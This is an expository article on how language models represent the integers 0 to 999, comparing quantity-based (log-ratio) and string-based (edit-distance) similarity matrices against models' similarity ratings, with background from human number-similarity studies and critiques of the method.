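# The geometry of number representations in language models, studied through similarity

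## What does it mean to map a language model's numbers by similarity?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, including the numbers in it. The same digits can be a quantity, as in a price, or a string of characters, as in a telephone number, and it is not obvious which of the two a model has learned to represent. One way to find out is to measure how similar every pair of numbers is for the model, then study the pattern of similarities. Psychologists developed this method to study people. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) applied it to six language models from 2024, using all the integers from 0 to 999.

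Marjieh and colleagues give the example of 911, a numeral (the written form of a number) that can be read as a quantity or as a string. As a quantity, 911 is one more than 910 and close to 899. As a string, it is the emergency telephone number in North America, and dialling 910 instead does not reach the emergency services. Which numerals are neighbours also depends on the reading. The quantities 911 and 899 differ by only 12, but the strings have no character in common at any position. The quantities 911 and 211 are 700 apart, but the strings differ in only one character. Marjieh and colleagues liken the problem to that of words with several meanings, except that here the meanings belong to different symbolic systems.

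### From text to hidden states

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, the units that the model handles as single items. Depending on the model, "785" is one token or three. Marjieh and colleagues stopped at 999 because, they report, every integer up to that point is a single token in the models they chose, so differences in how numbers are split don't affect the comparison.

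A language model has a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta whose internals are open to inspection, each embedding has 4,096 entries. Where "911" is a single token, the model learns its embedding the same way it learns the embedding of "the", rather than building it from the value 911 or from its digits. Any similarity between the embeddings of "911" and "912" therefore has to come from training.

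The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8b. Each layer adds something to the vector at every token position:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + g\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the vector of activations at position *i* after layer *j*, and $h_i^{(0)}$ is the embedding. The function *g* takes in the hidden states of the current and earlier positions, so a token's hidden state can depend on the context before it. The token "911" has the same embedding after "she dialled" as after "a total of", but its later hidden states can be quite different. The model uses the last hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

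Human infants have a rough sense of magnitude before they have number words, and children later attach the words to things they can see and count. A text-trained language model never encounters nine hundred and eleven of anything and learns about numbers only from the contexts in which numerals appear. Some of these contexts reflect quantity (price lists, scores, sentences about which of two figures is larger), and others reflect spelling (telephone numbers, flight codes, product names). Both quantity and spelling help to predict the next token, so there is no strong reason to expect training to favour one and discard the other.

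### Similarity judgments, and what people's judgments of digits look like

Searching a model's hidden states for a property named in advance, such as whether a number is even, can only find what the investigator thought of. Similarity offers a way around this limit. The investigator picks a set of items, obtains a similarity for every pair from a respondent, and enters the results in a similarity matrix, where the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the similarity of items *i* and *j*. Marjieh and colleagues call the notion of similarity neutral by construction, because nobody tells the respondent what should count as similar and the respondent has to supply the structure.

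Roger Shepard, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wrote an early computer program for recovering the structure in similarity data, described in *The Analysis of Proximities* (1962). For each pair of items, the program takes a score that steadily rises or steadily falls with the distance between them. The exact rule relating scores to distances can be unknown. From these scores, the program reconstructs positions for all the items in as few dimensions as possible. This is a form of multidimensional scaling (MDS), a family of methods that place items on a map so that the distances match the dissimilarities between items as closely as possible.

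Shepard, Kilpatric and Cunningham (1975), in *The internal representation of numbers*, applied scaling to the numbers 0 to 9, which participants saw as digits, number words or patterns of dots. Murphy, Rogers and colleagues note in *Beyond Magnitude* that there were only four participants, all colleagues or students of Shepard's at Stanford. When the participants judged the numbers as abstract concepts, similarity depended on magnitude, but also on parity (odd or even) and on whether the numbers were powers of two or of three. When they compared the digits' physical appearance, similarity depended on curvature and enclosed spaces, like the loops in 6 and 8. So people, too, have more than one geometry for the same numerals, and which one an experiment measures depends on the task.

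How far the abstract judgments depart from a simple number line is easiest to see in a reanalysis by Tenenbaum, in *Learning the structure of similarity*. His model has no map in it. It assigns the numbers to overlapping classes and adds up the weights of the classes that two numbers share:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_k w_k f_{ik} f_{jk} + c$$

The indicator $f_{ik}$ is 1 if number *i* belongs to class *k* and 0 if it does not, $w_k$ is the weight of the class, and *c* is a constant. Eight classes accounted for 90.9% of the variance in the judgments. The class with the largest weight, 0.444, was the powers of two (2, 4 and 8). Two others were the multiples of three and the odd numbers, and the remaining five were runs of consecutive numbers, which together represent magnitude. With the published weights and the constant, the similarity of 8 and 9 is 0.439, because they share only the class of large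 numbers (6 to 9). The similarity of 4 and 8 is 0.764, because they share both the powers of two and the run from 4 to 8. A number line can't reproduce this ordering, because 8 is nearer to 9 than to 4 whether the line is evenly spaced or compressed towards the top.

Tenenbaum and Shepard's group described the same similarity judgments very differently, as overlapping classes and as points in space. Shepard (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering*, treated maps and clusters as bringing out complementary aspects of one structure. Similarities limit which descriptions will fit but do not determine a single one, and this matters for everything built on such data.

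Children develop the adult pattern gradually. In *The Child's Representation of Number*, Miller and Gelman (1983) gave participants three digits at a time and asked which two belonged together most and which two least. Kindergartners and third graders judged by magnitude alone, as Noël, Rousselle and Mussolin report in *Magnitude Representation in Children*. Sixth graders still relied mainly on magnitude but had begun to use parity, which the adults in the study also used.

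Murphy and colleagues suspected that Shepard's four participants were too mathematical to represent adults in general. They repeatedly asked 23 undergraduates and nine graduate students of mathematics and computer science which of two digits was more like a third. They turned each group's choices into a two-dimensional map and tested whether a rule learned from the positions of eight digits would classify the ninth correctly. On the undergraduates' map, the rule was right 77% of the time for large versus small and never for odd versus even. On the graduate students' map, it was right 77% of the time for odd versus even but only 44% for large versus small. These percentages are coarse because, with nine digits, each digit counts for about eleven points. But the result is supported by a follow-up in which new participants were told to ignore magnitude. On the new undergraduates' map, the rule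 for odd versus even was right every time, and the rule for large versus small was still right 88% of the time.

University students know which digits are odd, even though their answers to the open question didn't show it. Similarly, a language model may represent a property well even if that property is missing from its similarity matrix. Non-experts' similarity ratings do sometimes reflect parity. In *A new similarity measure to reveal individual differences and growth* (Jansen, Foushee and Griffiths, 2018), 21 people on a crowdsourcing site rated all pairs of numbers from 0 to 9. Their ratings placed the numbers in order of size but also grouped them by evenness, oddness and shared factors.

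People can say which of 1 and 2 is larger more quickly than they can for 8 and 9, although both pairs differ by one. This fits Weber's law, which holds for many kinds of perception: the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the size of the things they compare. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) describes the usual interpretation, a mental number line with logarithmic compression, on which numbers get closer together as they get larger. If each number sits at its natural logarithm, 1 and 2 are 0.69 apart and 8 and 9 only 0.12. A rival account, in which the line is evenly spaced but its noise grows with magnitude, predicts much the same behaviour. Testing whether a language model's similarities are "number-like" therefore requires choosing between differences and ratios, and Marjieh and colleagues chose a distance that depends on ratios.

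### Distances without coordinates

Researchers use "the geometry of a representation" to mean the distances among its items and the arrangement that those distances imply. The items' absolute positions do not matter. Suppose one system holds the numbers 1, 2 and 9 at the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (9, 0), and another holds them at (0, 3), (0, 5) and (0, 19). The systems use different axes and different starting points, but the distances between the points are 1, 7 and 8 in the first and 2, 14 and 16 in the second. Each distance in the second is exactly double its counterpart in the first, so the two systems have the same geometry up to a change of scale.

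Similarity matrices make it possible to compare systems that have no parts in common. A hidden state with 4,096 entries has no natural counterpart in a brain scan or a set of ratings, but each can yield a matrix with one row and one column per number, and these matrices can be compared directly. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) turned this idea into a general method for neuroscience called representational similarity analysis (RSA). The investigator describes each system by its matrix of dissimilarities over the same items, then compares the matrices, typically by correlating their entries. If one of the matrices comes from a theory, the correlation tests that theory. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, explain that the matrix captures which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. Marjieh and colleagues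 describe their approach as closely related to RSA; they fit a model's similarities with two theoretical matrices, one treating numbers as quantities and the other treating them as strings.

A distance matrix gains this generality by leaving out what each neuron, or each direction in the hidden state, does. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* presents that as a strength, since the matrix summarizes a whole population of neurons and reflects everything a linear readout could extract from it. Leaving out this detail may also suit the study of numbers. Hu and colleagues argue that the relations among numbers stay constant when a model uses them for different tasks. On their account, the hidden state for 3 in a sentence about three apples can be far from the hidden state for 3 in a sentence about what comes after two, but the distances among the numbers 1 to 9 are much the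 same in both tasks.

### Ratings, probes and raw distances

There are three ways to get similarities between numbers from a language model. The simplest is to ask the model to rate them. Marjieh and colleagues prompted each model to rate the similarity of two numbers from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar) and to reply with only the rating. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so it also works on commercial models.

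With an open model, a researcher can instead fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries that predicts some chosen quantity. Marjieh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8b the rating prompt and took the hidden state at its last token. Because the model has processed both numbers by then, each hidden state belongs to a pair. The researchers fitted one probe to predict the number-like distance between the two numbers and another to predict their string-like distance.

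A researcher can also compare the activations for numbers directly, without the question or the fitting. Hu and colleagues fed models sentences such as "I have a total of 3 apples", recorded the hidden state at the number, and computed how closely the vectors for different numbers point in the same direction. Here each number has its own vector, and the similarities are calculated from those vectors.

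The three may not agree. A rating is the network's final output, and it reduces whatever the model has computed about a pair to a single score, under one wording of the question. The hidden states can contain information that has no effect on that score. Human ratings show a similar gap. In a second experiment by Jansen and colleagues, 84 adults rated pairs drawn from 20 numbers and also sorted the numbers by their mathematical properties. How much weight a person's ratings gave to a property was consistent across two separate sets of numbers, but was unrelated to how well that person sorted the numbers.

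A probe has the opposite weakness. Because the researcher fits it to a target, it can pick up a faint trace of that target among thousands of unrelated entries. Success shows that a weighted sum can extract the information, but not whether the model uses it.

Measuring raw distances between hidden states requires no target, but directions that vary more count for more. For example, a model might have only two entries per hidden state, one that grows slowly with quantity and one that records the last digit on a much larger scale. It could represent 19 as (1.9, 90), 20 as (2.0, 0) and 29 as (2.9, 90). By raw distance, 19 is 1 away from 29 and about 90 away from 20, so the numbers seem to be arranged mostly by last digit. A probe that puts all its weight on the first entry would recover a perfect number line from the same three vectors.

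## What would the matrix look like if numbers were pure quantities, or pure strings?

Suppose a model treated numerals only as quantities, or only as strings of characters. Either assumption gives a formula for the distance between two numerals, so we can compute all one million cells of the matrix for 0 to 999 without querying a model. The two matrices look very different, and we can derive every feature of both with simple arithmetic.

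### Quantities: a band that widens

For the number-like distance, Marjieh and colleagues use a formula that they credit to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and call the log-linear distance:

$$d_{\text{Log}}(x,y) = 1 - \exp\left(-\left|\log(x+\epsilon) - \log(y+\epsilon)\right|\right), \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

The small constant ε is there because the range includes 0, which has no logarithm. To turn a distance into a similarity, they divide it by the largest distance in the range and subtract the result from 1:

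$$s(x,y) = 1 - \frac{d(x,y)}{\max d}$$

The formula simplifies because a difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. If *x* is the smaller number and we ignore ε, the exponential term is *x*/*y*, so the distance is 1 − *x*/*y*. The largest distance in the range, between 0 and 999, is 0.9999999. Dividing by it changes almost nothing, so the similarity of two numbers is almost exactly the smaller divided by the larger. For positive whole numbers, ε changes the similarity by less than 0.00003.

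Psychologists who study how people compare quantities use the same ratio. *A Systematic Investigation of Accuracy and Response Time Based Measures*, a paper on tests of people's approximate sense of number, defines it as the smaller number of items divided by the larger.

The similarity between 0 and 1 is only about 0.0001, so 0 is almost as dissimilar to 1 as it is to 999. The row and column for 0 are therefore blank except in the cell where 0 is compared with itself. This is a side effect of choosing such a small ε. With ε = 1, the similarity between 0 and 1 would be 0.5.

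The matrix can be drawn as a square, with one number increasing to the right from 0 at the bottom-left corner and the other increasing upward. Two numbers have a similarity of 0.5 when one is twice the other, as with 10 and 20, 100 and 200, or 400 and 800. These pairs lie on two straight lines from the corner, one on each side of the diagonal. Pairs with any other given similarity also lie on straight lines from the corner. The area between the two lines for 0.5 is half of the square, so about half of all pairs have a similarity above 0.5.

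Because the rays spread apart, the band of high similarity around the diagonal gets wider as the numbers grow. The numbers with a similarity of at least 0.9 to 50 run from 45 to 55, a total of 11. For 500, they run from 450 to 555, a total of 106. This widening follows Weber's law. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* describes the same pattern in experiments on telling quantities apart, where the spread of responses grows in proportion to the quantity.

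Plain linear distance, |*x* − *y*|, predicts a different band. Its similarity over the range 0 to 999 is easiest to compare with the ratio when both have the same form. With *y* as the larger number:

$$s_{\text{linear}} = 1 - \frac{y-x}{999}, \qquad s_{\text{ratio}} = 1 - \frac{y-x}{y}$$

The linear measure divides the gap between two numbers by the largest number in the range, while the ratio divides it by the larger of the two. Lines of equal linear similarity run parallel to the diagonal, so the band has a constant width. Every number has a linear similarity of at least 0.9 to all numbers within 99 of it. The two measures are equal when the larger number in the pair is 999. They differ most among small numbers. For 1 and 100, the linear similarity is 0.90 and the ratio is 0.01.

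The measures can be hard to tell apart for larger numbers. In the item set used in *A Systematic Investigation*, the ratio and the difference correlated at −0.898. A matrix that covers every number from 0 to 999 is more likely to separate them. Marjieh and colleagues used linear distance as a control and found that it fit the models' ratings less well. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) likewise reports that a logarithmic matrix always matched the distances between hidden states better than a linear one.

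Some studies use the difference of logarithms without the exponential. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) wrote down several theoretical matrices before collecting any data, and the basic one was |log *x* − log *y*|. Its lines of equal similarity are the same rays, but they are spaced differently. By the plain logarithmic distance, 1 is twice as far from 100 (4.6) as from 10 (2.3), whereas by Marjieh and colleagues' distance it is 0.99 from 100 and 0.90 from 10, because the exponential compresses the distances for all large ratios toward the maximum. This compression matters for Marjieh and colleagues, who fitted the values themselves, but not for Cacioli, who correlated the rank order of the entries, which it leaves unchanged.

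### Strings: only four possible values

For the string-like distance, Marjieh and colleagues use edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance after the Soviet mathematician who introduced it in a paper on error-correcting codes (Levenshtein (1965), in *Binary codes capable of correcting deletions, insertions, and reversals*). It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or substitutions that turn one string into the other. Write *a*′ for the string *a* without its first character. Then:

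$$d_{\text{Lev}}(a,b) = \begin{cases} |a| & \text{if } b \text{ is empty} \\ |b| & \text{if } a \text{ is empty} \\ d_{\text{Lev}}(a',b') & \text{if the first characters match} \\ 1 + \min\{d_{\text{Lev}}(a',b),\; d_{\text{Lev}}(a,b'),\; d_{\text{Lev}}(a',b')\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here |*a*| is the length of *a*, and the three options in the last line are a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. For example, 785 and 791 both start with 7, which leaves 85 and 91. These start with different characters, and the option that leads to the fewest edits is to substitute 9 for 8, which counts as one edit. That leaves 5 and 1, which need another substitution, so the distance is 2.

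Numerals of up to three digits are never more than three edits apart, because each digit position needs at most one edit. Dividing the number of edits by 3 and subtracting the result from 1 gives four possible similarities: 1 for identical numerals, 2/3 for one edit, 1/3 for two and 0 for three. The string matrix therefore has four flat levels instead of the smooth gradient of the quantity matrix. Most of its entries are 0, since about 70% of pairs of three-digit numerals are three edits apart.

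### Squares, blocks, stripes and steep lines

All the structure in the string matrix comes from where the other 30% of the pairs fall, and that depends on which digits two numerals share.

Numerals from the same decade, such as 781 and 788, share their first two digits and are one edit apart, so their similarity is 2/3. The ten numerals from 780 to 789 are consecutive, so their pairs form a 10-by-10 square on the diagonal. Numerals that share only the hundreds digit, such as 712 and 785, are two edits apart and have a similarity of 1/3. They form a 100-by-100 block with ten of the smaller squares inside it. The three-digit numerals produce nine such blocks, which meet corner to corner along the diagonal.

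Numerals that share their last two digits, such as 385 and 785, are one edit apart and differ by a multiple of 100. Adding one to both gives 386 and 786, which also differ by 400, so the pairs line up parallel to the diagonal. These lines form long stripes at differences of 100, 200 and so on up to 900. The stripes are as strong as the small squares, at 2/3, although the numbers can be hundreds apart. A stripe weakens where one of the numerals has a single digit, because turning 5 into 105 takes two insertions.

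Two numerals that share only their last digit, such as 645 and 785, differ by a multiple of 10 and have a similarity of 1/3. These pairs form fainter stripes between the long ones. Inside a 100-by-100 block, the same stripes are brighter, because pairs such as 745 and 785 also share the hundreds digit and are only one edit apart. Because they share a tens digit, every numeral from 780 to 789 has a similarity of at least 1/3 to every numeral from 280 to 289, so each long stripe runs through a chain of faint 10-by-10 squares.

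Blocks and stripes also appear in music research, when engineers compare each moment of a recording with every other moment. According to AudioLabs, a research group in Erlangen, a block appears where some property of the music stays constant through a passage, and a stripe parallel to the diagonal appears where a sequence of sounds repeats. Similarly, when numerals are listed in counting order, the leading 7 stays constant from 700 to 799, and the endings 00 to 99 repeat in every hundred.

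The remaining pattern comes from insertions and deletions. Adding a digit to the end of 23 gives 230 to 239, each one edit away, and adding a digit to 24 gives 240 to 249. With the shorter numeral on the horizontal axis and the longer one on the vertical axis, these pairs form a steep line of slope 10, from 10 against 100–109 to 99 against 990–999. A weaker version occurs among three-digit numerals. Turning 123 into 234 takes three edits by substitution alone, but only two by deleting the 1 and adding a 4. The numeral 123 therefore has a similarity of 1/3 to each numeral from 230 to 239, and a faint line of slope 10 appears in every hundred. Since the matrix is symmetric, each steep line has a mirror image of slope 1/10.

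| Pattern | Digits shared | Example | Measure that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal band that widens | None needed | 450 and 500 (0.90) | Log-linear distance |
| Diagonal band of constant width | None needed | 401 and 500 (0.90) | Linear distance |
| 10-by-10 squares on the diagonal | Hundreds and tens | 781 and 788 (2/3) | Edit distance |
| 100-by-100 blocks on the diagonal | Hundreds | 712 and 785 (1/3) | Edit distance |
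| Long stripes at differences of 100, 200, … | Tens and units | 385 and 785 (2/3) | Edit distance |
| Fainter stripes at multiples of 10 | Units | 645 and 785 (1/3) | Edit distance |
| Steep lines of slope 10 | Digits shifted by one place | 23 and 234 (2/3); 123 and 234 (1/3) | Edit distance |

In the matrix row for 785, 29 numerals are one edit away. Nine differ only in the units digit (780 to 789), nine only in the tens digit (705 to 795), and eight only in the hundreds digit (185 to 985). The other three, 75, 78 and 85, are 785 with one digit deleted. Edit distance gives all 29 the same score, but by ratio their similarities to 785 range from 0.999, for 784 and 786, down to 0.096, for 75.

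Neither measure of quantity can produce a stripe away from the diagonal, because both the ratio and the linear similarity always fall as you move along a row away from it. Under either measure, 685 can't be more similar to 785 than 690 is. Such a stripe must therefore have another source. It could be spelling, but a representation with a part that repeats every 10 or every 100 would produce similar stripes.

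Edit distance produces another pattern when some numerals have decimal points. "2.5" is one edit from "7.5" but three from "3", so the matrix for a range that alternates whole numbers with halves should look like a checkerboard. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, saw this pattern in some matrices from embedding models, which are networks trained to turn a whole text into one vector, with similar vectors for similar texts. They compared the matrices with an ideal in which the similarity between phrases such as "5 meters" declines smoothly with physical distance.

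### 785, 791 and 685

Marjieh and colleagues use 785, 791 and 685 to show how the measures can disagree. As a quantity, 791 is more similar to 785 because it is only 6 away, while 685 is 100 away. The ratios give the same order, with 785/791 = 0.99 and 685/785 = 0.87. Edit distance reverses it, because changing 785 to 791 takes two edits, for a similarity of 1/3, while changing 785 to 685 takes one, for a similarity of 2/3.

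The table below gives both measures for these three numerals and three others. Ratios are above the diagonal and string similarities are below it.

| | 78 | 685 | 699 | 700 | 785 | 791 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **78** | 1 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| **685** | 1/3 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.873 | 0.866 |
| **699** | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.890 | 0.884 |
| **700** | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.892 | 0.885 |
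| **785** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.992 |
| **791** | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Numerical and string similarity differ most for 699 and 700. The numbers are consecutive, with a ratio of 0.999, but they share no digits, so their similarity by edit distance is 0. The reverse happens with 78 and 785, which are a single edit apart even though one is about ten times the other.

A model's similarities could also combine the two measures. Suppose they were a weighted average, with weight *w* on the string similarity and 1 − *w* on the ratio. The ratio is 0.120 higher for 791, and the string similarity is 0.333 higher for 685. The two differences cancel when 0.120(1 − *w*) = 0.333*w*, which gives *w* ≈ 0.26. The string similarity would therefore need only slightly more than a quarter of the weight for 685 to be more similar to 785 than 791 is.

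### Where the predictions overlap

The two measures make partly overlapping predictions. Numerals that share a hundreds digit are never more than 99 apart, so the blocks of the string matrix sit on the diagonal, where the quantity matrix is also bright. Across the number pairs on which Marjieh and colleagues evaluated their probes, the correlation between the two measures is 0.266, which is low enough for a regression to separate their contributions.

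High similarity near the diagonal is therefore weak evidence for either reading. The edges of the blocks are more informative. Similarity would drop suddenly between 699 and 700 if numbers were strings, because all three digits change at once, but not if they were quantities. As a string, 700 is more similar to 799, which shares its first digit, than to 699.

Even a sharp edge can have more than one explanation. One of Cacioli's matrices adds a fixed amount to the logarithmic distance whenever two numbers have different numbers of digits. The distance between 9 and 10 is then 0.105 + 1 = 1.105, larger than the distance between 4 and 9 (0.811). This formula describes a number line with a jump in it and doesn't depend on which digits two numerals share. But edit distance predicts much the same pattern over the values 4 to 20, where Cacioli looked for a jump at 10. Any two single-digit numerals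 are one edit apart, as are any two numerals from 10 to 19, while most pairs that straddle 9 and 10 are two edits apart. A jump at 10 therefore fits both explanations. Their predictions differ at 200, where the leading digit changes but the number of digits doesn't.

Changing the number base also separates the measures, because it changes a number's spelling but not its quantity. In base 8, 785 is written 1421 and 685 is written 1255. Their ratio is still 0.87, but they are now three edits apart. The strong stripe at a difference of 100 disappears, and new ones appear at powers of 8. For example, 721 is 64 less than 785 and is written 1321, which is one edit from 1421. Marjieh and colleagues used this test with three of their models, in bases 4 and 8.

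All of these string patterns assume that the edits are made to characters. Opitz and Michail also calculated edit distance over tokens, and the results were identical for the models whose tokenizers split numbers into digits. In the models that Marjieh and colleagues studied, each numeral up to 999 is a single token, so any two different numerals are one token edit apart, and the matrix would have the same value everywhere except on the diagonal. If blocks and stripes appear in those models' ratings, the models must have learned something about how their number tokens are spelled, because the tokens themselves don't contain that information.

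## What do models say when asked how similar two numbers are?

In their main experiment, Marjieh and colleagues asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt listed the two numbers on separate lines, each after the label "Number:", which may slightly encourage models to compare them as quantities. Nothing else in the prompt indicated whether to compare sizes or spellings.

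All six models date from 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet are closed, so outsiders can query but not inspect them. The other four have downloadable weights: Llama-3.1-8b and Llama-3.1-70b from Meta (with 8 and 70 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral.

Covering every pair in both orders takes a million queries per model, which cost about $160 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers therefore ran the prompt only once per ordered pair. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to zero, so the model always output the token it considered most probable. They then averaged the ratings from the two orders to get a single entry for each pair, such as 785 and 791.

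### What the matrices look like

All six matrices differ from both theoretical ones. Each has a dominant bright region around the diagonal, as the quantity measure predicts, and fainter structures beside it, which neither the ratio nor linear distance can produce.

In the matrices of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the bright region breaks into blocks along the diagonal. This suggests that digits affect the similarity ratings, because ratings based only on a smooth number line would change gradually, without sharp edges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's matrix had no such blocks under this prompt, but they appeared when the prompt marked the numbers as strings. Marjieh and colleagues describe the matrices of the two Llama models and Mixtral-8x22B only in general terms, as having a dominant diagonal region and some additional structure.

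### How much each measure explains

To put numbers on the mixture, Marjieh and colleagues fitted each model's ratings with a weighted sum of the two theoretical similarities, one based on edit distance and one on log-linear distance:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, s_{ij}^{\text{Lev}} + \gamma\, s_{ij}^{\text{Log}}$$

They standardised the values first, then used linear regression to find the α, β and γ that minimise the squared errors. The explained variance, R², is 1 if the weighted sum reproduces every rating and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average rating. They also ran the regression with each measure alone, and with linear distance in place of log-linear distance.

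| Measures in the regression | R², averaged over six models |
|---|---|
| Log-linear distance and edit distance | 0.726 |
| Log-linear distance alone | about 0.608 |
| Edit distance alone | about 0.214 |
| Linear distance and edit distance | 0.567 |

The amounts that the two measures explain separately add up to 0.822, which is more than they explain together, because the measures overlap. For example, a high rating for 712 and 785 counts in favour of both.

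Edit distance alone explains 0.214 of the variance, and adding log-linear distance raises the total to 0.726, so log-linear distance contributes 0.512 that edit distance can't explain. Log-linear distance alone explains 0.608, and adding edit distance contributes another 0.118. Either distance could account for a further 0.096, but we can't tell which from this regression. Neither explains the remaining 0.274.

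The number-like share is more than four times the string-like share. But a share of variance is very different from a weight here, because a measure that varies little can't explain much variance, even if the model responds strongly to it. Ratios are spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 over all the pairs, with a variance of about 0.083. String similarities have a variance of only about 0.032, because most pairs are three edits apart and score 0.

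We can correct for this, because a measure's unique share is proportional to its variance times the square of its weight. For a hypothetical model with exactly the average shares, the weight on string similarity is about 0.77 times the weight on the ratio. If the two weights are scaled to add up to 1, string similarity gets a little over 0.4. Although the string share is only 0.118, this weight is well above the 0.26 at which 685 becomes more similar to 785 than 791 is.

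The models also differ widely from one another. For GPT-4o, log-linear distance alone gives an R² of about 0.43 and edit distance alone about 0.36. For Llama-3.1-70b, the values are 0.78 and 0.11. Given the overall averages, the other four models must average about 0.61 and 0.20. Even Llama's 0.11 is partly due to overlap between the two measures. Their correlation is 0.266, so ratings that followed log-linear distance perfectly would still give edit distance an R² of about 0.07.

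The result for linear distance supports using a ratio. When linear distance replaces the ratio in the regression, the contribution beyond edit distance falls 31%, from 0.512 to 0.353. Over all pairs from 0 to 999, linear similarity and the ratio correlate at about 0.82, so each accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the other. If the models' ratings depended on the ratio, and linear distance helped only by resembling it, the contribution should fall by about a third, which is roughly the observed drop.

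### The unexplained quarter

Some of the remaining 0.274 may come from the form of the regression rather than from a third kind of similarity. The regression allows only straight-line relations. If a model rated every pair with a ratio above 0.8 close to 1 and every other pair close to 0, its ratings would depend only on the ratio, but the fit would still be imperfect. Edit distance is also a coarse measure. It treats 784 and 185 as equally similar to 785, whereas a model might give more weight to a shared first digit than to a shared last one.

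The number of digits may also affect the ratings. Cacioli found that whether a pair straddles 10 explained 5% to 27% of the variance in the distances between hidden states, beyond what logarithmic distance explained. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* attributes 8% to 15% of the variance to digit count and 55% to 63% to logarithmic magnitude. These are measurements of activations, and ratings could behave differently. But a jump in the ratings at 100 would affect the 18% of cells in the 0–999 matrix that pair a number below 100 with one of 100 or more.

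Numbers can also be similar in properties that showed up in people's judgments of single digits, such as parity and shared factors, or through association. For example, 911 and 112 are both emergency telephone numbers, which neither measure takes into account.

### How stable are the ratings?

Part of the unexplained variance could also come from unstable ratings. Marjieh and colleagues repeated the whole experiment once at a temperature of 0.7, which lets a model sometimes output a rating other than its most probable one, and compared the new matrices with the originals.

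| Model | Correlation between the runs | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.956 | 0.044 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0.916 | 0.080 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.864 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4o | 0.862 | 0.070 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.831 | 0.102 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.787 | 0.089 |

The broad pattern appears in every model, but the models differ a good deal. For Mixtral-8x22B, the correlation between the two runs is 0.787, so one run accounts for only 62% of the variance in the other.

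Repeated runs at temperature zero give nearly the same ratings, but this doesn't make the individual ratings precise. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 41% to a rating of 0.7 and 40% to a rating of 0.8. At temperature zero it outputs 0.7. If the probabilities for the next pair are 40% and 41%, it outputs 0.8. The matrix then shows a step of 0.1 where the model's probabilities barely changed, and no theory of similarity will predict where such steps fall. With an open model, one could avoid this problem by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

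The rerun also used the same wording, so it can't show how much the ratings depend on how the question is phrased. It doesn't address the awkward fact that the rating is itself a number, which the model has to write as text.

Models do not use rating scales evenly. Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, compared four models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions. The trained versions' scores for translations, on a scale from 0 to 9, bunched heavily around 8, even though the distribution of human scores varied considerably between language pairs. Changing the range of the scale reduced the bunching more than changing the temperature did. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) likewise reports that models' scores for texts shift with the format, range and sign of the numbers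 on the scale. Both studies tested scores for text, so they don't show how large the effect is for pairs of numbers. But Marjieh and colleagues used a single scale, from 0 to 1, so their design can't separate a model's similarity judgments from the way it uses that scale.

Ordinary rounding would do little harm. If a model worked out the ratio exactly and rounded it to the nearest tenth, the ratio would still explain 99% of the variance in its ratings, or 84% if the model used only 0, 0.5 and 1. Rounding can't create the blocks either. It would divide the smooth gradient into bands whose edges follow the lines of equal ratio, which fan out from the corner of the matrix, rather than into squares with corners at 200 or 300. Bunching of the kind that Sato and colleagues found is more damaging, since a model that answers 0.8 to half of all pairs no longer distinguishes among them.

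Averaging the ratings from the two orders also hides any effect of order. Ratings of 0.9 and 0.5 for the same pair average to 0.7, as do two ratings of 0.7. Both theoretical measures are symmetric, so they can't explain a difference between the orders, and averaging removes that difference before the regression. The R² of 0.726 is therefore a share of the variance in the averaged ratings, and it would be lower for the raw ratings unless order made no difference. The size of the gap is unknown, but there is some reason to suspect one, because the Llama models' answers depended partly on order when Marjieh and colleagues later asked the models to choose between two quantities.

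The confidence intervals are too narrow. Marjieh and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.725 to 0.726 for the combined R² of 0.726. They calculated it by bootstrapping over pairs, which means resampling the pairs with replacement 1,000 times and recalculating R² each time. This treats the pairs as independent, but every number appears in 999 pairs with other numbers. If a model's ratings for 100 are unusual, all 999 of those pairs shift together. Cacioli's studies of hidden states account for this with a Mantel test, which shuffles the numbers instead of the pairs, so that a number's whole row and column move together.

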